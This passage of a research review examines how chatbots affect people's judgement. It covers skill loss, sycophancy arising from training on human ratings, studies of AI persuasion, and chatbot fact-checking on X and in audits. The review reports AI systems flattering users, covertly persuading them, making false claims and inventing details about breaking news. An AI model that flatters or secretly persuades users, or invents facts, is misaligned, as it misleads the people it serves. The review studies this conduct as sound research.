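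The student survey by Choudhuri and colleagues, which also relied on self-reports, has the same weakness. Students who were keen on technology, comfortable with risk and confident with computers were more likely to report disengaging, so enthusiasm and technical confidence seem to offer no protection, contrary to a common assumption.

### From fractions to claims

Working out a fraction is very different from deciding whether to believe something. To check the claim about the speed limit and road deaths, the resident needs some arithmetic, but also has to think to ask about deaths in earlier years, look them up, and be willing to doubt a claim they may want to believe.

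The trials by Bastani and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues suggest that people who let a chatbot do their calculations get less practice at calculating. Contractor and Reyes suggest that AI can add to the background knowledge people use to notice that a claim looks odd. Shen and Tamkin found the largest loss in debugging, which is closer to evaluating a claim because both involve finding a fault in something that looks finished. The reading questions are closer still, but their short texts contained everything needed to answer them, and participants had no stake in the answers, such as whether ancient farmers grew maize. None of these trials tested whether people would look for missing evidence, question a claim they liked or say that they didn't know.

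Willingness to try might carry over from one kind of task to another more easily than knowledge of fractions does. If someone gets used to instant answers in arithmetic and then gives up sooner on a confusing news story, a small effect could matter a great deal. None of these trials tested that. Liu and colleagues followed fractions tasks with more fractions and reading tasks with more reading.

When AI is nearly always available, how well people do long division without it may not matter much, although Liu and colleagues argue that pupils need fractions in order to learn algebra. Unaided ability matters more for judging claims, including whether the AI's answer is right, because people can't safely leave that check to the same AI.

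### What a decisive trial would need

A trial that settled the question would have to last about a year and test how well people judge claims. At the start, participants would judge new claims without AI. Some of the claims would be true, some false and some misleading in the way the road-deaths figure was. Participants could search the web with AI summaries switched off, and they could answer "I don't know". Researchers would then randomly assign them to use an ordinary chatbot freely, to use one that gives hints before answers, or not to use chatbots for factual questions. Everyone would judge fresh claims after six and twelve months.

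A few additions would separate the three kinds of loss. Some claims would cover a subject that all participants had to study during the year, to reveal any failure to learn. Others would need only skills that participants had shown at the start, so a fall in those scores would suggest that they had lost either the skill or the will to use it. To tell these apart, researchers could pay a random half of each group for correct answers. If payment closed the gap, participants still had the skill but had stopped making the effort. A final test, after everyone had spent a month without AI, would show whether any loss lasted.

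The hardest part would be getting participants to stick to their assigned groups. Researchers can't lock people out of chatbots for a year, though they could pay them to stay away and check a sample of their devices. Imperfect compliance makes a trial much more expensive because it needs more people. Each group needs about 15.7 / d² people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups at the usual significance threshold. For a difference of 0.2, roughly what Liu and colleagues found in their second experiment, that is about 390 people per group. If only half of the participants stick to their assignment, the measured difference falls to about 0.1, and each group needs nearly 1,600.

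## Whether chatbots strengthen what users already believe

The trials of unaided performance used questions in which participants had little stake. On politics, health or a family quarrel, people often have an answer they would like to hear, and a chatbot could reinforce their confirmation bias. It may give a slanted answer when the question is slanted, or agree with whatever opinion the user expresses. If it has a memory, it may keep fitting its answers to that opinion in later conversations. However, chatbots have also talked people out of conspiracy theories.

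### Slanted questions

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies, with 9,906 people, of how beliefs affect what people search for and what they learn. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs about topics such as nuclear energy and caffeine, then wrote a search term they would use to find out more. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned one way, and they tended to lean towards what the person already believed. The link was weak, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.24, so prior beliefs explained at most about 6% of the variation in how the terms leaned.

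The correlation rose to 0.34 when people searched for the health effects of a food or drink they had chosen because they were unsure about it. Only 8% of them said they had been looking for confirmation, so most of the slant was probably unintentional.

Leung and Urminsky tested whether slanted searches change beliefs by assigning people search terms. For example, some searched Google for "Nuclear energy is good" and others for "Nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, their beliefs differed in the direction of the assigned search on all six topics, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. In a follow-up, people with different search terms all saw the same balanced results and their beliefs did not differ, so it was the results people read that had changed their minds, rather than the wording of the search alone.

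Chatbot answers had a similar effect. The researchers showed 774 people an answer from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to one of these slanted queries. Beliefs about petrol prices, crime and nuclear energy ended up about half a standard deviation apart, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view. But the participants had not written the queries, so the study doesn't show how often people's own questions have this effect.

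Another study let some people search Google in their own words and had others use a balanced search term. In the first group, if one person started out a point more positive about caffeine than another, the gap between them afterwards was 0.64 points on average. In the second, it was 0.55 points. Balanced results slightly reduced the influence of earlier beliefs, but most of the initial difference remained in both groups.

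Nikhil Sharma, Q. Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao found in *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024) that people asked more one-sided questions with a conversational AI system than with ordinary web search. A chatbot that shared their opinion made this worse. The experiments used early systems, but the finding may still apply because people still have to put their questions into words.

### How training can reward agreement

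Even an impartial chatbot can give a slanted answer to a slanted question. Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, adds further bias. A likely cause is training on human ratings, which also makes chatbots more useful.

During training, a chatbot might produce two replies to the message "I think the 20 mph limit has failed. Am I right?" One agrees, and the other explains that the figures are inconclusive. A rater picks the better reply. The developer uses many such choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which replies raters prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that the reward model scores its replies higher.

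Now suppose that 55% of raters choose the agreeable reply. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, and the size of the penalty is often written as β. In the standard mathematical description of this training, with only these two replies to choose from,

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (55/45)^(1/β)

If the chatbot agreed with users half the time before training, it will agree 55% of the time afterwards if β is 1, and 88% of the time if β is 0.1. A slight preference among raters can therefore unintentionally give the chatbot a strong tendency to agree.

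People seem to prefer replies that agree with them. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024) that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. In the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), participants rated replies that took their side as 9% to 15% better than replies that didn't.

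In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, which, combined with other changes, had weakened the reward that kept sycophancy in check. Users who tried the update before its general release had liked it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead with the release because of the favourable results.

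This pressure does not necessarily make each generation of chatbots more sycophantic than the last. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, using 60 messages that each stated which way the user was leaning on a decision. All the models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but the researchers found no upward trend after 2024. Participants also rated an especially sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than an ordinary one. People may like agreement only up to a point, and developers can train against sycophancy.

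A chatbot's memory could have a similar effect even when the user asks a neutral question. A driver who once complained about speed limits might later ask how the new limit is working and get an answer that favours that complaint. The evidence is thin. *AI Pandering*, an audit of ChatGPT and of Grok, the chatbot built into X, examines whether sycophancy persists when a simulated user starts a new conversation on an unrelated topic. OpenAI said in 2025 that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general effect. Users can also pick a chatbot that suits them, and partisans on X differ in whether they ask Grok or its rival Perplexity to check a post.

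### What agreement is worth as evidence

Agreement can mislead even a user who reasons perfectly. Suppose someone is 60% sure of a claim, and assumes that the chatbot is three times as likely to agree if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives

odds after agreement = odds before × (chance of agreement if true ÷ chance of agreement if false)

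The user starts with odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. One agreement triples the odds to 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82%. A second agreement triples them again to 13.5 to 1, or about 93%.

But if the chatbot is just as likely to agree when the user is wrong as when the user is right, its agreement is not evidence, and the user's confidence should stay at 60% however often it agrees. A user who has reached 93% did the arithmetic correctly but wrongly assumed that the chatbot was more likely to agree with a true belief than a false one.

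Real chatbots fall somewhere in between, because they sometimes disagree with users. The figures below are invented, and each row starts from a belief of 60%.

| Chatbot agrees if the claim is true | Chatbot agrees if the claim is false | Justified belief after it agrees | Justified belief after it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 82% | 18% |
| 95% | 80% | 64% | 27% |
| 100% | 100% | 60% | It never disagrees |

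Agreement from the chatbot in the middle row is very weak evidence that the user is right, but its disagreement is still a good reason to reconsider. Asking the same chatbot twice adds less evidence than the calculated rise from 82% to 93% suggests. The calculation assumes that the two answers are independent, but a chatbot that was wrong once will often repeat the error.

A chatbot can also raise confidence without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) adapts a classic task by the psychologist Peter Wason, who told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed "even numbers going up in twos" and proposed sets such as 8, 10, 12. Each set fitted the rule, so they grew more confident in their guess. The rule was that the numbers went up, which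 they could have discovered by trying 1, 2, 10.

In Batista and Griffiths's version, a chatbot supplied examples. An unmodified GPT model behaved much like one told to supply examples that fitted the user's guess. Among the 105 people who used the unmodified model, average confidence rose by 5.4 points over three rounds, though individual changes varied widely. People given random examples of the true rule saw numbers that contradicted their guesses. A sycophantic chatbot's examples can all be true and still mislead, because it selects them to fit the user's guess.

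### What agreeable chatbots do to people's judgement

The clearest evidence of harm concerns personal conflicts. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots. One endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, while the other tended to disapprove. After eight exchanges, users of the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Other participants imagined being in a dispute, read a reply that took their side or said they were in the wrong, and then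 wrote to the other person. Half of those whose reply took their side apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

None of these experiments included a neutral chatbot or a group that received no advice, so the gaps could arise because agreement hardened people's views, because disapproval softened them, or both. Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as approval. They measured the "dependence" in their title through ratings of trust and people's stated willingness to use the chatbot again, which was 13% higher after agreement, but did not observe whether anyone actually used it again.

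*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) included a neutral comparison. Across three experiments, 3,285 people in the United States talked to a chatbot about gun control, abortion, immigration or healthcare. Some chatbots had instructions to validate the user's view and others to challenge it. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), another group in the first two experiments used a chatbot without special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

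Talking with the validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while talking with the challenging ones did the opposite. The third experiment separated the effects of validation and one-sided facts. The facts did most to make attitudes extreme, and the validation did most to make the conversation enjoyable. A chatbot that stopped validating users but still chose facts that supported their views could therefore still make those views more extreme. Participants also considered the validating chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased, so they had little reason to discount what the validating ones told them.

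Findings about chatbots without special instructions are the most relevant to ordinary use. Conlon and Schwardmann report that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of these chatbots on political attitudes.

### An agreeable chatbot that brought people together

Conlon and Schwardmann tested ordinary sycophancy on a wider range of decisions. Each of their 1,510 participants faced ten of 30 tasks, which included investing money, forecasting a company's earnings and rating a policy that would raise both incomes and inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone or after talking to one of two chatbots. One imitated ordinary products, and the other was instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

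Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, even though it was clearly sycophantic, with 62% of the arguments it raised supporting the user's leaning. The more sycophantic chatbot supported the user in 77% of its arguments and hardly changed the gap.

The result surprised most specialists. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people further apart.

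One reason it didn't is that 38% of its arguments went against the user, and it also supplied facts and calculations. On tasks with a correct answer, people who used it were somewhat more accurate. The Bayes example leaves this out because it treats a reply as a yes or no. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it, like someone who knows that the chatbot in the middle row of the table agrees most of the time. If so, more flattery than they are used to would still affect them.

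People who use AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning, which fits this explanation, although frequent users may differ from others in many ways. The explanation fits less well with other experiments, in which some participants called sycophantic chatbots "objective" or unbiased. People can't allow for a bias they don't perceive, unless they do so unconsciously.

The tasks also limit what the experiment can show. Most participants had formed their leaning a few minutes earlier, on a problem they had never seen. People change their minds about how much to invest more easily than they admit fault in a quarrel with a sister. When two people with different tastes move closer to agreement on a question with no correct answer, neither is necessarily better informed.

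Still, the result supports the *Financial Times* data editor's argument that AI tends to draw users towards mainstream consensus and expert judgement, as reported in Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026).

### Chatbots that argue back

When researchers tell a chatbot to argue against a belief, it often weakens that belief. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. A chatbot then addressed that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

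Later work has repeated the result. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review of nine trials in which such conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs by 0.45 standard deviations on average. It also cites a 2025 follow-up, by a team that included Costello, in which the method worked even when people thought they were talking to a human.

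These results count against the idea that people accept only what they already believe. But chatbots can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. Whether a persuasive chatbot makes people's beliefs more or less accurate depends on which side it argues for and whether its claims are true.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it in writing with an AI or human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI models instructed to persuade moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a human persuader.

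The AI's advantage came largely from the amount of information it provided. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

The number of claims predicted the persuasiveness of a group of conversations better than the number of accurate claims did. People whose persuader made more false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that it had lied. Rathje and colleagues similarly found that selected information changed opinion, but in their study one-sided facts hardened users' existing attitudes, whereas these conversations often moved users away from their own side. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion, so agreeable language can also accompany an argument against the user's view.

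Most of the change wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9.

### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Researchers chose the subject of discussion in these experiments, but Velez and colleagues let people choose their own. They paid 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a purpose-built chatbot. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally over the next eight weeks. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

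Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts correspond to 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and 21 percentage points.

The main obstacle was that basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants with the modified chatbot never saw a mention, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Mentions were also brief. Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert arguments moved even the people they reached by only about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

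Timing may account for some of the remaining difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, when such effects are largest, while most of the covert arguments were days or weeks old when their effect was measured.

The covert chatbot argued against its users, so the experiment does not directly test whether chatbots reinforce existing beliefs. Chatbots also rarely have the opportunity to do so. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which 5.75% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss these subjects about once every 12 days.

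However, a chatbot that reinforces users' existing beliefs would face fewer obstacles. Users of the covert chatbot rated it as more biased than the unmodified one and were less willing to keep using it. A chatbot that agrees with its users is less likely to put them off. It also doesn't have to find a chance to bring up a subject, because it can agree when the user raises one.

### Whether the instructions explain the difference

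The conflicting results might reflect differences in what chatbots are told to do. Chatbots can generally shift users' beliefs when instructed to, whether towards a true claim or a false one. Without such instructions, they tend to affirm what users already believe, but it is less clear that this strengthens those beliefs.

| Experiment | Chatbot's instructions | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
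| Rathje and colleagues | Validate the user's political view | Neutral chat | Attitudes became more extreme |
| Rathje and colleagues | None | Neutral chat | No effect on attitudes |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Build confidence in the user's leaning | No chat | No detectable change in the gap between users |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Imitate an ordinary chatbot | No chat | Gap narrowed by about a fifth |
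| Batista and Griffiths | None | The same users two rounds earlier | Confidence in their guess rose |

Beliefs hardened in only one of the three tests of ordinary chatbots, the number task. In that task, the chatbot's examples were almost the only evidence people had, whereas on gun control or investing they could draw on what they already knew. In the other two experiments, beliefs hardened more when the chatbot was made more sycophantic, which supports the view that the effect depends on the chatbot's design.

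The conditions without instructions to persuade or validate are closest to everyday use, but researchers still chose the topics, paid people to talk and measured the result within minutes. Cheng and colleagues came closer to everyday use by studying people's own quarrels, where they found harm. Advice and support are among the most common uses of chatbots, so an agreeable chatbot has more chances to affect how people see a quarrel than how they vote.

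The eight-week trial is the most realistic in other respects, because participants could talk about whatever they liked. But it had no comparison group without a chatbot, so it can't show how an ordinary chatbot affects beliefs over time.

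## How accurate chatbots are as fact-checkers, and what their verdicts do to readers

People also ask chatbots to check other people's claims. Whether this leaves them better informed depends on how often the chatbot's verdict is right and how they respond when it is wrong.

### "Is this true?" on X

Any X user can tag Grok under a post and ask whether it is true, and Grok replies in public. Perplexity has a similar account. "Is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X, according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception.

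Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. Supporters of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier studies with professional fact-checkers and with groups of ordinary people found the same pattern.

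Grok's verdicts don't simply follow the politics of its owner, Elon Musk. Mantzarlis notes in *Who gets Grokked the most?* (2026) that Grok still relies on sources Musk has disparaged, such as Wikipedia and Reuters.

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 posts in many languages that invoked Grok between March and May 2025. They classed 17.8% as attempts to verify something and 36.6% as general requests for information. The median reply had only 44 views, so a typical verdict reaches few people besides the person who asked for it.

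In their data, 76.8% of users invoked Grok only once, which they describe as widespread but shallow adoption. But they used a random sample of Grok's replies, so a person who asked many times may appear in it only once. Even if the sample included one in ten exchanges, a person who asked ten times and appeared in the sample would have about a 60% chance of looking like a one-time user. The real sample probably included a smaller share, since Renault and colleagues' figures imply about 22 million interactions with the two bots over their whole period. The true share of one-time users is therefore probably well below 76.8%.

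Many of the posts that people question are accurate. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Of the posts Grok rated true or false, it rated 51.4% true. Professional fact-checkers mostly pick claims they suspect are false, and only 8% of the verdicts in a database covering 39 organisations were "true". A chatbot that could recognise only false claims would be little use for about half of the posts Grok rated.

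### Why 64% is the benchmark

Renault and colleagues found that the two bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts they had both rated. On 13.6% of these posts, one bot rated the claim true and the other rated it false. If each of those claims was either true or false, one bot was completely wrong each time, so at least 6.8% of the two bots' ratings across all the posts they both rated were completely wrong.

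Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok's ratings matched the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's did 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time.

Fact-checkers disagree because many posts are partly right. For example, a post might claim that a speed limit cut road deaths by a third. One fact-checker may call it true because the numbers are correct, while another calls it misleading because the comparison starts from an unusually bad year. A chatbot can't match both verdicts, so the fair test is whether it agrees with fact-checkers as often as they agree with each other.

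A bot could still agree with fact-checkers more often than they agree with each other. Suppose every post has one right verdict, each fact-checker finds it 80% of the time, and no two ever make the same mistake. Two fact-checkers would then agree on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of posts. A bot that was always right would agree with each of them 80% of the time, and one that agreed 54.5% of the time would be right on about 68% of posts. These assumptions are too simple for real posts, but they show that 54.5% agreement does not mean the bot is wrong almost half the time.

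The sample of 100 posts is small for a study of more than 1.6 million requests. If each post counts as one observation, chance could move a figure such as 54.5% by about ten points in either direction. Even so, Renault and colleagues report that both bots agreed with the fact-checkers significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. This comparison can be more precise than the separate figures because the bots and the fact-checkers rated the same posts.

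A later version of the paper, which Wack and Warren cite, uses 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The gap between these two rates was 9.5 points in the earlier version and 1.4 in the later one, but more than half of the change came from lower agreement among the fact-checkers. The Grok figures in the two versions may also describe different systems. In the earlier version, the models that developers can access directly did about as well as fact-checkers, while the bot on X did worse.

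Either way, the comparison is with individual fact-checkers rather than edited articles that link to their evidence. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, which gives readers little to check.

### Fifteen models and six ratings

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to rate more than 6,000 political claims that PolitiFact had already checked. The models could choose any of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or say that they didn't have enough information.

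The researchers scored them with a measure called macro F1. For each rating, precision (P) is the share of the model's uses of it that match PolitiFact's, and recall (R) is the share of PolitiFact's uses that the model finds. The two are combined as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a model rates 100 claims "Half True", PolitiFact gave that rating to 60, and 30 claims are in both groups. Precision is 0.3, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.375. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all six ratings, and a perfect score is 1. Choosing ratings at random would score about 0.17 at best.

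Standard models without web search scored between about 0.1 and 0.3, so some did no better than chance. Different kinds of help had very different effects:

| Help given to the models | Change in macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Working through intermediate steps | +0.06 on average |
| Web search, GPT-4o | +0.50 |
| Web search, GPT-4o mini | +0.35 |
| Web search, Google's Gemini models | Worse than without search |
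| Summaries of PolitiFact articles, standard models | +0.26 to +0.66 |

DeVerna and colleagues built a database of more than 24,000 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave each model the few that most resembled the claim, which they call curated evidence. When they provided six summaries, the right one was among them 98% of the time. The best score with summaries was 0.90, compared with 0.27 without them, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*.

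DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited by their access to the right information, not by their ability to reason about it. But each summary also stated PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could do well by finding the matching summary and copying the rating. The experiment shows that models can reliably look up a fact-check. Testing whether they can judge the evidence themselves would require summaries that leave out the verdict.

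Some of the gain from web search probably has the same explanation. When the two GPT models with search were not given the curated summaries, they linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 44% and 46% of their answers.

The low scores may also understate the models' accuracy. Choosing "Mostly True" when PolitiFact chose "Half True" counts as completely wrong, though human fact-checkers often differ by that much. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence of how accurate the best current models are.

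### Answers about the news

Many people ask chatbots about the news without asking them to check a claim. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC worked with public broadcasters in 18 countries. Journalists assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages.

They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrongly attributed in 31%, and 20% had major problems with accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information. The 45% is not an error rate, because a correct answer can still lack a proper source. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing, according to the EBU. If the four assistants gave equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

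The full report by the EBU and BBC says the assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study, although the two studies can't be compared directly. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures in July 2026. Those figures describe assistants that are now more than a year old.

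More recent tests have had mixed results. In January 2026, NewsGuard, which rates news sites, asked 11 chatbots about ten false claims, and they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a joint test by NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

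The comparison with search engines is useful because many people would otherwise have used a search engine. But both tests used only false claims, so a chatbot that called everything false would get a perfect score. Jordaan (2026) reports in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* that chatbots can also lend some legitimacy to conspiracy theories by getting the facts right but the context wrong.

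### Full Fact's trial

In February 2026 the British charity Full Fact began testing chatbots on claims it was about to debunk. Its reporters put a neutrally worded question about the claim to Grok, ChatGPT and several versions of Gemini just before publishing an article, and again afterwards. In the first five months they identified 39 major errors. For example, most of the models they asked labelled an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real.

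Full Fact's list of 39 errors has 33 entries from before publication and six from afterwards. A single entry can cover up to four models, so the total is not a count of wrong answers. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked or how many answers were right, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the trial. Its reporters also chose claims that had already misled people, which are probably harder than average.

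OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developers' interface instead of ordinary ChatGPT, and had sent links to social-media posts instead of the pictures and videos themselves. The second point matters a lot, because 27 of the 33 entries from before publication concern pictures or video. If a model can't open the link, its description of the picture is a guess. That might explain why ChatGPT described an AI-generated image of a rally in Wigan as a car boot sale. Still, the answer should make clear when the model can't see a picture, and ordinary users send links too.

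Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its own website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tested them. Two of the three versions were from an older generation, but the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came from what Full Fact called Google's most recent generation and appears in seven of the 33 entries. Google's test is weak evidence because the company ran it after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, by which time Gemini could have found Full Fact's articles online.

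### Why breaking news is the weak point

Chatbots can fail in different ways when they check recent news. One video in the trial showed a fire near Glasgow Central Station. Grok identified it as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT said that it showed a residential building on Corkidi Street in Tel Aviv, and that an Israeli news outlet had first posted it on 26 October 2024.

A model's training data can't cover events that happen after training ends. If the model doesn't search the web, or finds nothing useful, it can only guess, as it does when it invents a court case. The outlet, date and street that ChatGPT gave were probably guesses of this kind.

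If the model does search, it finds whatever people have already published, which in the first hours of a rumour may be mostly the rumour itself. Anyone can caption a video "missile hits Tel Aviv" in seconds, but showing that it came from Glasgow takes longer, because somebody has to find the original. Reporters seldom write about things that didn't happen, so there may be no news report about an invented event.

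The search may then return 50 posts with the same caption. If 49 of them copied the first, together they are no better evidence than one post. A model that treats repetition as confirmation will become more likely to repeat the rumour as it spreads. The choice of sources also matters. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) tested four assistants on 100 claims and found that Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited unreliable ones more often on sensitive topics.

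At this stage, the right response is often to suspend judgement. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok declined to give a verdict on only 2.1% of the posts it answered about, although it gave a mixed verdict on another 20%.

People also tend to ask for verification early. In Bobek and colleagues' data, half of the requests came within about six hours of the original post, and Grok's median response time was under three minutes. For posts that got a helpful Community Note, the median wait was 21 hours. Speed is a chatbot's main advantage over human checkers, but it also means that many of its answers come before anyone has established the facts.

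The problem recurs in major news events. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes how X users turned to Grok in June 2025 as AI-generated footage of strikes and recycled footage spread widely. Mantzarlis lists later failures over the Bondi Beach attack, the killing of Alex Pretti and American strikes on Iran. He advises against trusting Grok on fast-moving stories, but adds that research suggests its verdicts may be "more right than wrong at scale" and improve over time. Grok can be unreliable on breaking news and still do well in studies, because most claims are no longer new when researchers test them. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that their test, which used claims PolitiFact had already checked, did not address breaking news.

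### Correct after somebody else has checked

Chatbots' answers can improve after fact-checkers publish their findings. When Full Fact asked a second round of questions after its articles appeared, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture or a miscaptioned Green Party video gave the right answer. Grok and one Gemini model also corrected their answers about two other claims, citing Full Fact's articles.

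Two Gemini models, however, still described a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real. Grok withdrew an invented quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said he was not the mayor.

When a chatbot correctly debunks a false claim, it may be repeating what a fact-checker has already published. This is still useful, because it brings the finding to people who would never have read the article. But a test on old claims overstates how well the chatbot would do without fact-checkers' work. If fact-checkers published less, its accuracy would probably fall most on new or obscure claims that no one else had investigated, and less on claims that official records or ordinary news reports can settle. Some claims are too local for any fact-checker to examine, and on those a chatbot may only ever guess or repeat the rumour.

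### Readers follow right and wrong verdicts

An accurate verdict improves people's judgement only if they take it into account. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 2,159 Americans and 40 political headlines, half of them true. Participants saw the headlines alone, with fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, or with fact-checks written by people.

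ChatGPT correctly labelled 18 of 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other two. Of 20 true headlines, it labelled three correctly and four incorrectly, and was unsure about 13. Participants who had to see its verdicts scored 4.5 points lower on discernment between true and false headlines than those who saw none, though the difference could be due to chance. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines.

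ChatGPT's failures made readers' beliefs less accurate. When it called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by about 13 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by about 9 points, although this result comes from only two headlines.

The human fact-checks gave readers much better information about true headlines, for which ChatGPT usually gave no verdict. Participants also knew that ChatGPT had written its fact-checks, but nobody told them who had written the others. The comparison therefore does not show that people ignore fact-checks because a machine wrote them.

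Newer systems did better in an experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans. The AI fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) helps to explain the difference. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about each one, and then rated the headline again. The chatbot used GPT-5.1, searched the web and was instructed to cite a fact-checking site if possible. It labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the version and the type of headline.

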